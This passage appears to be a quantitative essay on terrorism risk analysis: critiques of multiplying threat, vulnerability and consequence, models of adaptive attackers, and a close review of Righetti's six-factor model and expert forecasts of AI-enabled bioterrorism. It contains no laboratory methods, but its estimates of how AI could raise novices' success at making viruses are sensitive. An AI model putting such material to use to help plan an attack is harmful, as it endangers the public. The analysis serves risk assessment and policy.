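Vulnerability is supposed to be the chance of success given that an attack occurs. At A that chance is 1, so the formula gives the right answer, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But an engineer who inspected A on random days would report a vulnerability of 0.5.

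Uncertainty about attackers' capability creates the same problem in an event tree. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the experts don't know whether a group is competent, with a 90% chance of completing each step, or incompetent, with a 10% chance. A competent group would succeed 72.9% of the time and an incompetent one 0.1%, so if the two possibilities are equally likely, the attack has a 36.5% chance of success. Multiplying the average chance for each step, 50%, gives only 12.5%. This is too low by a factor of almost three, because the group's unknown competence affects every step.

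The risks to separate targets also can't always be added together, because targets can depend on one another. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) point out that what matters in an attack on a power grid is whether it causes a blackout, not whether it hits a substation. If two substations back each other up, losing either one does little harm, but losing both could be a disaster. Scoring each substation separately would miss this interaction.

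In 2010, the National Research Council accepted that risk is some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, written f(T,V,C), and called this a suitable way to break the problem down. But it rejected multiplying the three terms to calculate terrorism risk, because they are usually not independent. It granted that analysts could in principle estimate conditional distributions and still multiply them. However, they could not so simply represent feedback, in which a decision that changes one term also changes the others.

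### An attacker who sees the defences

Feedback arises because attackers can look at the defences before choosing a target. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two sites, North or South, and a successful attack on either would kill 100 people. Without added protection, an attack has a 50% chance of success at North and a 40% chance at South. The attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, so it chooses North. The defender can afford to reduce the chance of success by a total of 40 percentage points, split between the sites in any way.

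| Defence | Expected deaths from an attack on North | Expected deaths from an attack on South | Forecast if the attacker stays at North | Result if the attacker chooses again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 points at North | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 25 points at North, 15 at South | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Spending everything at North saves only 10 lives, because the attacker moves to South, much as someone refused by one AI model may try another. A defender who assumes that the attacker will stay at North would expect to save 40. The best plan makes the two sites equally attractive to the attacker and saves 25.

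The assumption can also make a defence look worse than it is. If the attacker would give up unless they could expect to kill at least 30 people, the last plan would prevent the attack, but the forecast would still be 25 deaths. According to the National Research Council, analysts overstate the value of a defence when they ignore attackers' ability to switch targets, and understate it when they ignore deterrence.

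Historical success rates are a poor guide to what happens when attackers switch from one kind of attack to another. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented data on two kinds of attack, A and B, by elite and ordinary attackers.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
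| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B as with A. A has the better overall record only because elite attackers usually choose it. A defender who has only the totals would conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed and would defend against it. If that defence pushed everyone towards B, and each group's success rates stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to about 49%. The success rates might well change, because the 91% for elite attackers using B comes from just eleven attacks, and they may have chosen those attacks for being easy. The example still shows that a past success rate combines the weakness of the defence with the skill of the attackers.

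The success rate also depends on how patient attackers are. Suppose the chance of success changes from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. An attacker who waits for a day with at least a 50% chance will wait two days on average and succeed 75% of the time. One who waits for at least a 90% chance will wait ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. Vulnerability is therefore 75% or 95% against the same defences, depending on the attacker's patience. Brown and Cox consider the formula ambiguous for this reason, unless the analyst specifies how the attacker decides when to attack.

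An attacker who knows the defender's risk estimate can make it wrong. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they will probably fail, and chooses the third. The attack ranked most likely is then never the one that happens, whatever order the experts choose. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and chooses their first option, any ranking predicts the attack correctly, even a random one. Keeping the estimate secret would prevent this, but attackers could still watch the defences.

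### Calculating the attacker's choice

Two-level optimisation, which Cox recommends as an alternative to the formula, includes the attacker's response in the calculation. For each defence *d*, the analyst finds the attack *a* that would cause the greatest expected loss L, and then chooses the defence for which that loss is smallest:

minimise over *d* the maximum over *a* of L(*d*, *a*)

In the example of North and South, the maximum is the larger of the two expected death tolls in each row, and the smallest of these maximums is 25.

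The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) describes a version with a third level, in which the defender limits the damage after the attack using resources already in place, such as a vaccine bought beforehand. It also describes a decision tree that keeps much of DHS's event tree but replaces each random draw for a terrorist's decision with the branch that has the highest expected damage. Another model uses game theory to analyse both sides' choices together and derives the probability of each attack from them.

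All of these models need an assumption about what the attacker will know. Brown and Cox illustrate this with two attack plans, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Plan B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, and so the one to defend against.

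Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise they try A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, so it is now the best defence, even though the defender has the same information as before.

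The table gives the expected deaths that remain under each defence. In the last row, the attacker can research both plans, prefers A if both will work, and does nothing if neither will.

| What the attacker can find out | Defend only against B | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

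A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the defence with the smallest worst case, which here means defending against both. This approach, called robust optimisation, doesn't require a probability for each row. It results in 60,000 additional expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing.

Brown and Cox also claim that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans, since there may then be no attack. Such research does make an attempt less likely, but it can increase the expected harm. With no defence, it lowers the chance of an attempt from 100% to 72% but raises expected deaths from 600,000 to 720,000, because every attempt then succeeds.

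### What these models need to know

To predict the attacker's choice, an analyst has to know what the attacker wants. The National Academies assume that attackers try to maximise whatever the defender tries to minimise. They cite a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence, and concede that other terrorists may have different priorities. If the assumption is wrong, the defender does no worse than the model predicts, because the plan already allowed for the most damaging attack. This guarantee covers only the attacks the analyst thought to include, and the defender may spend a lot to prevent an attack that nobody wanted to carry out.

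The models also assume that the attacker is rational enough to notice the defences, compare the options and choose the best one. This is plausible for an organised group with time to plan, but less so for the disturbed and erratic lone attackers whom Amodei discusses. A worst-case plan still protects against such people, but forecasts of what they will do are much less reliable.

Standard game theory often assumes common knowledge: each side knows the other's aims, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Adversarial risk analysis, which *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis, drops this assumption. The analyst assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe, then calculates how likely each attack is. This still requires expert judgement, but the experts estimate the attacker's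 aims and information instead of which attack the attacker will choose.

### The case for probabilistic assessment

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends the use of probabilities for terrorists' actions. It calls expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and argues that any probability, whether about a terrorist or a reactor, depends on what the assessor currently knows. A terrorist's decision isn't random to the terrorist, but the defender is uncertain about it, and probability is the normal way to express uncertainty.

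In a letter responding to Brown and Cox, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

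Brown and Cox are right that the formula can mislead even careful experts and that nobody should assume its rankings are correct. But a counterexample does not show how often the formula fails, or that another method would do better with 28 agents and thousands of uncertain inputs. They call better risk analysis "easy", but the National Research Council had found a year earlier that fully game-theoretic methods were not ready for problems of realistic complexity. Brown and Cox also cite research in which experts forecasting political and military events did slightly worse than random guessing. Expert opinions about what attackers want may not be much better, and the alternative models depend on those opinions.

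Probabilistic assessment is easiest to defend when the question is narrow. The National Research Council reports that some experts accept it when the scenario is constrained enough to make a probability of attack reasonable. Analysts who use event trees also have to write down each step and assumption, so others can find mistakes. The National Academies' own decision tree would have kept much of DHS's work on the stages of an attack and its consequences.

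Nobody can check any of these models against a record of catastrophic attacks. JASON, a group that advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2009 that predictive models of rare events that have never happened cannot be validated, and recommended working on smaller parts of the problem that researchers can test. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which is part of DHS, cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some of its grant programmes so that its priorities would depend less on guesses about attackers. This moved its formula part of the way back towards a model without motive.

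The proposed replacements also leave out part of motive. The 2008 committee advised DHS to delete the stage that estimated how often a group attacks, so the committee's decision tree compares attacks without estimating how many there will be. This is reasonable for an agency choosing among defences if the number of attempts is the same under every option. But an analyst estimating the probability of a catastrophe also needs to estimate the number of attempts, and knowing which target an attacker would choose is not enough to do that.

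## A six-factor model of AI-assisted bioterrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates the number of attempted attacks. His model converts the result of a capability test into a yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic. He estimates that if AI let an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates make a known virus, and also helped them plan an attack, the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% a year. The model is simple enough to check by hand, and doing so shows that much of the increase comes from capability and motive rising together.

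### A chain of steps

Righetti built on several earlier frameworks, including one by Sandberg and Nelson (2020). Their paper, *Who Should We Fear More*, asks whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. In its risk chain, an actor who already intends harm has to pass N steps before a biological event occurs. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors are common and very powerful ones are rare.

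The number of steps affects whether weak or strong actors are expected to succeed more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 weak actors with a 30% chance of passing each step, and 10 strong actors with a 90% chance. With ten steps, the expected number of successes is 0.06 among the weak and 3.5 among the strong. With three steps, it is 270 among the weak and 7 among the strong. Each step triples the strong actors' relative chance of success, but there are a thousand times as many weak actors, so the strong are expected to have more successes only if there are at least seven steps.

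In Sandberg and Nelson's full model in *Who Should We Fear More*, too, the likeliest perpetrator is a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly become likelier as the number of steps falls. The model treats the steps as independent only once an actor's power is fixed, so it avoids the mistake of multiplying success rates averaged across competent and incompetent groups. It doesn't estimate how many actors intend harm, because its chain of steps starts after an actor has formed that intent.

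### Six factors and three groups

Righetti replaces the continuous scale of power with three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. Each group has its own values for the first four factors.

| Factor | What it measures | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| A, actors | People in the group who could afford the equipment | Capability (resources) |
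| L, laboratory success | Chance of making a known virus in a working laboratory with no interference | Capability (skill) |
| O, operational success | Chance that someone who can do that would also succeed in the real world, without being stopped | Mostly opportunity |
| R, attempt rate | Chance per year that a person puts at least a month of effort into causing an epidemic | Motive |
| E, escalation | Chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people | Consequence |
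| D, deaths | Deaths if it does | Consequence |

The expected number of deaths per year is

(sum over the three groups of A × L × O × R) × E × D

Without D, the formula gives the expected number of epidemics per year, which, when this small, is almost the same as the probability of at least one epidemic in a year.

A "lone" attacker here means one to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. The model therefore excludes Aum Shinrikyo and all state programmes. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, so AI has the most room to make a difference. He suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level of capability.

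### Where the inputs come from

The number of actors is the easiest factor to estimate. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant doctorate in the United States. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to include past graduates (discounting older ones), by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to cover the whole world. This gives about 90,000, which he raises to 150,000 after checking private sources.

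Experts disagree much more about the chance of laboratory success. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that most novices could succeed, while others doubted that even a biologist with a doctorate could manage a virus outside their specialty. An earlier panel of 12 experts had given novices a chance of up to 5% and highly skilled people 55 to 75%. A survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biologists with doctorates. Righetti settled on 1% and 20%, with 90% credible intervals of 0.1 to 4% and 5 to 50%.

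To estimate the chance of operational success, he looked at other crimes that need planning and secrecy, most of which give only an upper or lower bound. Two of 32 post-war plots against US presidents injured their target, and he treats that 6% as a lower bound because presidents are so well guarded. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 78%.

Righetti puts the chance of escalation at 20%, based largely on private conversations whose details he withholds as sensitive. He gave little weight to the survey's answers to a related question because they fell into two separate clusters. His interval of 10 to 40% lies between those clusters and may understate how much respondents disagree. He bases his estimate of deaths on records of natural epidemics, with a central value of 2.5 million and a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

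The table gives the central values that Righetti uses, with an arrow where he changes a value for the AI scenario.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

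In the original, the row for operational success is wrongly labelled as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the numbers are success rates. If they were failure rates, the model would give about 306,000 capable people today, and Righetti reports 89,000.

Some values also differ between parts of his paper. For people without a doctorate, the probability of operational success is 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% would raise the final probabilities to about 0.2% without the AI and 2.0% with it. That is a large change to result from an inconsistency in the paper, although it is well within the credible intervals.

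### From a trial result to a probability

The AI scenario starts when AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, AI must raise by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months. It must also help graduates write an attack plan that scores 7 out of 9 with judges appointed by the US national security community. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

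The trial by Hong and colleagues is the nearest published test of the laboratory threshold, and it found no such gain. But the top of its confidence interval corresponds to an increase of about 11 percentage points, so the trial doesn't quite rule out such a gain, even for models from mid-2025. The trial also didn't test the whole process, which the threshold requires.

Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations and reports medians with 90% credible intervals.

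| | Without the AI | With the AI, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Probability of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15 to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The overlap between the intervals is no reason to doubt that risk rises in the model, because both columns use the same uncertain inputs, such as the chance of escalation. An error in one of these inputs moves both results in the same direction.

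The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the probability rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with low attempt rates. On the central values, biologists with doctorates account for 74% of the risk without the AI and 21% with it. Weaker actors then contribute more of the risk than stronger ones, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model, although here the AI makes the steps easier rather than reducing their number.

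Motive matters more here than it first appears. Even without the AI, only about one in six capable people in the model has a doctorate in biology, but they dominate the baseline because Righetti assumes they attempt an attack ten times as often as science graduates. Amodei, by contrast, suggested that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. If all three groups started with the science graduates' rate, and AI still doubled it for people without a doctorate, the probability would rise eighteenfold, from 0.07% to 1.3%. The final probability would be almost the same as in Righetti's version, but AI would account for much more of it.

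Righetti calls the death figures expected deaths, but they are medians of a very skewed distribution, and the mean is higher because of the small chance of enormous losses. If the results form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the means are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without the AI and 58,000 with it. A comparison of average harms should use the means, which would put the increase at about 50,000 deaths a year instead of the 12,000 that Righetti reports.

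In another scenario, AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses. The probability rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but the median number of deaths reaches 52,000 a year because each epidemic is expected to be far worse.

### Three ways the factors depend on one another

People who succeed in the laboratory are likely to be unusually able or determined, so they should also be better than average at the operational work. After some reviewers of an early draft pointed this out, Righetti raised his estimate of operational success for people without a doctorate above the roughly 20% he would give an average member of that group. The raised estimate is the conditional term of the chain rule, the probability of operational success given laboratory success. He made the adjustment by judgement rather than by adding a correlation to the model.

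If AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work from 1% to 11%, those who can are a less select group, so their operational success should fall. AI's help with planning should raise it. Righetti assumes that these effects roughly cancel, so operational success is the same in both scenarios. The model therefore can't show how much the planning help contributes, even though it is one of the two things that define the scenario.

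Persistence also raises the chance of success. Righetti estimates that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. Of 100 people who try for one month, about 32 would still be trying at three months, 16 at six months, and 8 at a year. He checked this estimate against terrorist plots and, more loosely, against diets and New Year's resolutions.

Persistence enters the model through laboratory success. In the survey, the median chance of success for a science graduate was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. A rough calculation combines these with the curve:

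| Effort before stopping | People out of 100 | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 68 | About 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16 | 0.8% | 0.13 |
| 6 to 12 months | 8 | 3.5% | 0.28 |
| A year or more | 8 | 7% | 0.56 |

The total is just under 1 in 100, which matches Righetti's 1%. More than half the successes come from the 8 people who continue for at least a year. Most novices would give up within a few months, so AI would have to make them much faster to help many more succeed.

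In the AI scenario, Righetti adds the trial's full 10 percentage points to the 1%. This is a problem because the 1% is an average that includes people who give up early, while the trial measures success over three months. If the gain applied only to the 32 in 100 who last that long, the average for science graduates would rise to about 4% instead of 11%, and the final probability would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The true figure might lie between these, since AI could also help some people finish sooner or persuade them to continue.

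Finally, better odds of success can lead more people to try, so Righetti doubles the attempt rates of both groups without a doctorate. He does not change the rate for biologists with doctorates, although their chance of laboratory success also doubles.

No data support the assumed doubling, and the model's other inputs could justify a larger increase. Biologists with doctorates are about 50 times as likely as science graduates to succeed overall, and attempt an attack ten times as often. If their better chance of success fully explained the difference in attempts, an elevenfold improvement in science graduates' chance of success would roughly quadruple their attempts. Applying the same increase in attempts to both groups without a doctorate would give a final probability of about 2.0%. But biologists may also try more often because they are more aware of the option, and AI might not change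 that awareness in other people.

### Capability and motive together

Righetti doesn't separate the effect of the higher success rates from that of the higher attempt rates, but the central values in his tables are enough to do so. The figures below come from multiplying those values, so they differ slightly from the medians of his simulations.

| | Attempt rates unchanged | Attempt rates doubled for people without a doctorate |
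|---|---|---|
| Capability without the AI | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Capability with the AI | 0.69% | 1.14% |

Greater capability alone adds 0.53 percentage points and greater motive alone adds only 0.04, but together they add 0.97. The interaction between them therefore accounts for about 0.41 points, or some 40% of the whole increase. Doubling the attempt rates has little effect today because so few of the extra attackers would succeed, but it has a much larger effect once more than a tenth of science graduates can do the laboratory work.

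If the attempt rates rose tenfold instead of twofold, the result would be about 4.7%, and the interaction would account for 80% of the increase. If the attempt rates didn't change, the result would be 0.69%. The result can therefore vary by a factor of about seven, depending on how many more people would attempt an attack because of AI.

Righetti varied laboratory success and attempt rate in a sensitivity analysis of science graduates only. Raising their laboratory success to 10% gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 2,000 at the baseline. Raising their attempt rate to 1 per million gives fewer than 33,000, and doing both gives more than 100,000. The interaction contrast is therefore at least 59,000 deaths a year, which is larger than the sum of the two separate increases.

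An attempt rate of 1 per million is more than 30 times his central estimate and above his credible interval, so this shows how the model behaves under extreme inputs and isn't a forecast. He concludes that ignoring such interactions could cause a large underestimate of the risk. That is true if AI attracts attackers, but if news of better safeguards or surveillance deterred them, ignoring the interactions would overestimate the risk.

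### Why the attempt rate is the weakest input

Righetti compares four kinds of evidence on the attempt rate, and they differ enormously.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Past attempts by science graduates to get comparable weapons | 0.01 | Estimate |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | 0.1 | Estimate |
| Numbers of people with beliefs that might justify an epidemic | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
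| Survey answers about science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |

He chose 0.03 for science graduates, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3. He chose 0.3 for biologists with doctorates, partly because of specialists such as Bruce Ivins.

The main text's rate for assassination plots appears to be a mistake. It gives about 0.1 plots per million person-years, based on 32 plots in 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year). The appendix uses the same 32 plots and an average adult population of 175 million since the Second World War, but gives one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, because 175 million people over about 80 years is 14 billion person-years. The rate is therefore about 0.002 per million, more than 30 times lower than the figure in the main text.

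The appendix also estimates that a given person has a one in a billion chance per year of making a serious attempt, or 0.001 per million, which is below the whole interval in the main text. Using this estimate for both groups without a doctorate, and still doubling it in the AI scenario, gives probabilities of 0.12% without the AI and 0.28% with it. AI would then roughly double the risk instead of multiplying it by seven.

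The higher rate could be closer to the truth, because public records miss many plots. US law enforcement agencies don't have to report every plot they stop, and people who give up may never come to anyone's attention. Public sources list about eight US incidents this century involving the poison ricin, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people who intend to use it is above ten a year, over 30 times as many. If records missed epidemic plots to the same extent, the appendix's rate would rise to about 0.03 per million, the value in the main text. But the experts' figure for ricin is an impression, and epidemic plots might be easier or harder to notice than ricin plots.

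The total number of attempts is another check on the main rates. If the rates apply to everyone in each group, they imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, almost all of which would fail. Righetti reads past cases as showing about two attempts by science graduates in 30 years, but his rate for that group implies 18 over the same period. Either most attempts have gone unrecorded or the rates are too high for the groups as a whole. He could instead mean the rates to apply only to capable people, but his evidence comes mostly from populations where few people are capable, so it doesn't measure those rates.

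Even a complete record would be a poor guide to the future, because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and half were carried out by people inspired by a group they had no connection with. Media coverage can also produce copycats, as some studies have found for suicides and public shootings. The first deliberate epidemic, or even a much-publicised failure, might change the attempt rate more than AI does. However, Covid-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

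With so few events, a rate of one attempt per decade is hard to distinguish from one per century. Righetti expects further public research to reduce the uncertainty about this factor less than for the others, though governments with access to secret intelligence may do better.

### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. They read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, then gave their own range for every factor. An interactive version of the model calculated results from their inputs, and they could override these results with a final judgement. They later saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

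Their combined median was 0.1% a year without the AI (0.01 to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1 to 3.3%). Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. These figures are close to Righetti's, even though some reviewers' intervals for the same factor did not overlap. The median superforecaster put the science graduates' attempt rate at 0.01 to 1 per million, a range about three times as high as Righetti's.

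The six experts expected a smaller effect from AI than Righetti did:

| | Righetti | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 → 981,000 | 75,000 → 350,000 |
| Probability of an epidemic per year | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 → 14,000 | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The experts' probability triples, while his rises sevenfold, and their estimate of expected deaths increases by less than half. Because there were only six experts, one or two different answers could change these medians considerably. Medians from separate questions also don't have to be consistent with each other.

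The reviewers' agreement with Righetti's estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they saw his estimates before making their own. He acknowledges this anchoring and accepts it because he wanted to give them detailed information. Their review is better evidence that the model's structure is reasonable, since most of them stayed fairly close to its results when they could have overridden them. It adds little evidence about the attempt rate, because the reviewers had no better record of past attempts than he did.

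## Expert forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The people who reviewed Righetti's model could override its result with a final judgement. Direct forecasting consists entirely of such judgements. A researcher asks specialists or practised forecasters how likely a catastrophe is, and these respondents combine capability, motive and opportunity in their heads. They can allow for any dependence between the factors, but nobody else can see how they do so.

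### The risk in 2028

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how that probability would change if AI had reached certain capabilities by early 2026, or if certain safeguards were in place. Righetti used some of the answers as inputs to his own model.

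The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

| What the expert assumes | Probability of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
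| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar.

The order of the second and third rows is surprising, because the median expert considered an AI passing the troubleshooting test slightly more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to make influenza. The test consists of 322 written questions about virology experiments, on which leading experts averaged only 22%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. An AI that passes it may or may not be much use to a novice, whereas the scarcity of skill would have largely disappeared if half of all non-experts could make influenza. The difference between the forecasts may be noise, but the experts may also have taken the test score as a sign that the AI would be powerful in many other ways.

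Both safeguards reduce opportunity. One keeps the weights of AI models (the numbers needed to run them) unpublished and protects the models against jailbreaks. The other legally requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 90%.

That total could reflect very different contributions from each safeguard. If the two were equally effective and worked independently, either one alone would cut the risk from 1.25% to about 0.7%. If an unrestricted AI could help attackers get around DNA screening, screening alone might achieve much less, and most of the reduction would come from having both. RAND (2026) similarly argues that no single safeguard is sufficient, but that layering nine of them could meaningfully lower the risk.

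### What else would be true if AI passed the test

The experts' 1.5% risk estimate was for a world where AI passes the virology test by early 2026. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, and a world where it happened so early would probably also have better AI agents, more automated laboratories and wider use of AI. It might have stricter safeguards too, because governments would be more worried. The fivefold increase from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore doesn't show how much passing the test would itself raise the risk.

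Statisticians write the probability of an epidemic in a world where AI has the capability as P(epidemic given capability). The causal question is about P(epidemic given do(capability)), where "do" means that somebody adds the capability and changes nothing else. Suppose an expert believes that AI will pass the test only if overall AI progress is fast, and that fast progress means a 1.5% risk of an epidemic. If equally fast progress without the virology skill would still mean a 1.2% risk, the skill itself adds only 0.3 percentage points. The expert would answer 1.5% in the survey regardless of how much of that risk the skill adds.

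Nor is 0.3% the baseline risk as defined earlier, because it already includes some chance that AI passes the test. An expert who gave that a 10% chance, and was consistent, would put the risk without it at about 0.17%:

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%

The two worlds would then differ by a factor of nine instead of five.

Working with SecureBio, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already met this condition by April 2025, matching the best team of virologists. When the institute surveyed another panel, some time after August 2025, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. If the experts had meant that this skill would by itself raise the risk to 1.5%, later forecasts should have been close to that figure.

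The panels had different members, and some of the second panel may not have known about o3's result. The question also changed slightly to include outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, although that should have raised the answer. Still, the most natural explanation is that people gave the test less weight once AI had passed it and little else seemed to have changed. Using the 1.5% figure as the current level of risk assumes that the test score was what worried the experts.

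The institute has begun to put similar questions to AI models. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave a median probability of 0.47% that AI will cause a global catastrophe (one that kills at least a tenth of humanity) by the end of 2030. When each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents such conditional forecasts as "a way to study how capabilities and policy interventions shape catastrophic risk". They can show which developments would signal higher risk, but the factor of 1.42 does not isolate the effect of capability, because a high capability score would probably come with more investment and wider use of AI.

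### Forecasting the laboratory trial

The second panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked them to predict the result of the trial with 153 novices before it was known. The median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks were:

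| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, or they may have had less practice at forecasting. With groups this small, none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, but the ranking held in more than three-quarters of their resamples of the data.

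The superforecasters were clearly closer on the overall success rates, but it is much less clear whether they predicted uplift better. Their medians imply that AI would double the success rate, whereas the virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third, which is nearer to the trial's ratio of 0.79. Both predictions fall within the trial's confidence interval, so the trial can't show which group understood the effect of AI better.

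The panel also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had most accurately predicted how novices would perform in the laboratory trial, the median was 0.18% and the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. They therefore disagreed about the outbreak almost as much as the full panel did. Most of their disagreement is probably about something the trial didn't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

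Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The range of answers also became much narrower. Parry and colleagues suggest that the evidence and the other forecasts helped build consensus. But people also move towards a group's answer when the group knows no more than they do, and the survey can't separate the two influences. The narrower range is therefore weak evidence that the panel became more accurate.

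### Why five times the skill would only double the risk

Parry and colleagues then asked the panel to imagine that someone repeats the trial in 2026 with newer models, and that 25% of novices with AI complete the core tasks, against 5% without it, a fivefold uplift. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which the researchers describe as a twofold increase (strictly, 2.3 times).

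If all the risk came from novices, and nothing else about them changed, a fivefold increase in their chance of success would multiply the risk by five. The panel's lower figure could mean that much of the risk comes from other people, or that other factors would partly offset the gain in skill. Let *w* be the share of today's risk that comes from novices, and *m* the factor by which their attempts and opportunity, multiplied together, change. The risk is then multiplied by

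(1 − w) + 5 × w × m

Many combinations of *w* and *m* give the panel's 2.3:

| Share of today's risk from novices | Implied change in novices' attempts × opportunity |
|---|---|
| 20% | Rises by about half |
| 33% | No change |
| 50% | Falls by about a quarter |
| 100% | Falls by about half |

A forecaster in the first row thinks AI makes novices more likely to try, or less likely to be stopped. A forecaster in the last row thinks something, such as better safeguards, will hinder them. Both would give the same answer to the survey, although they disagree about whether capability and the other factors rise together.

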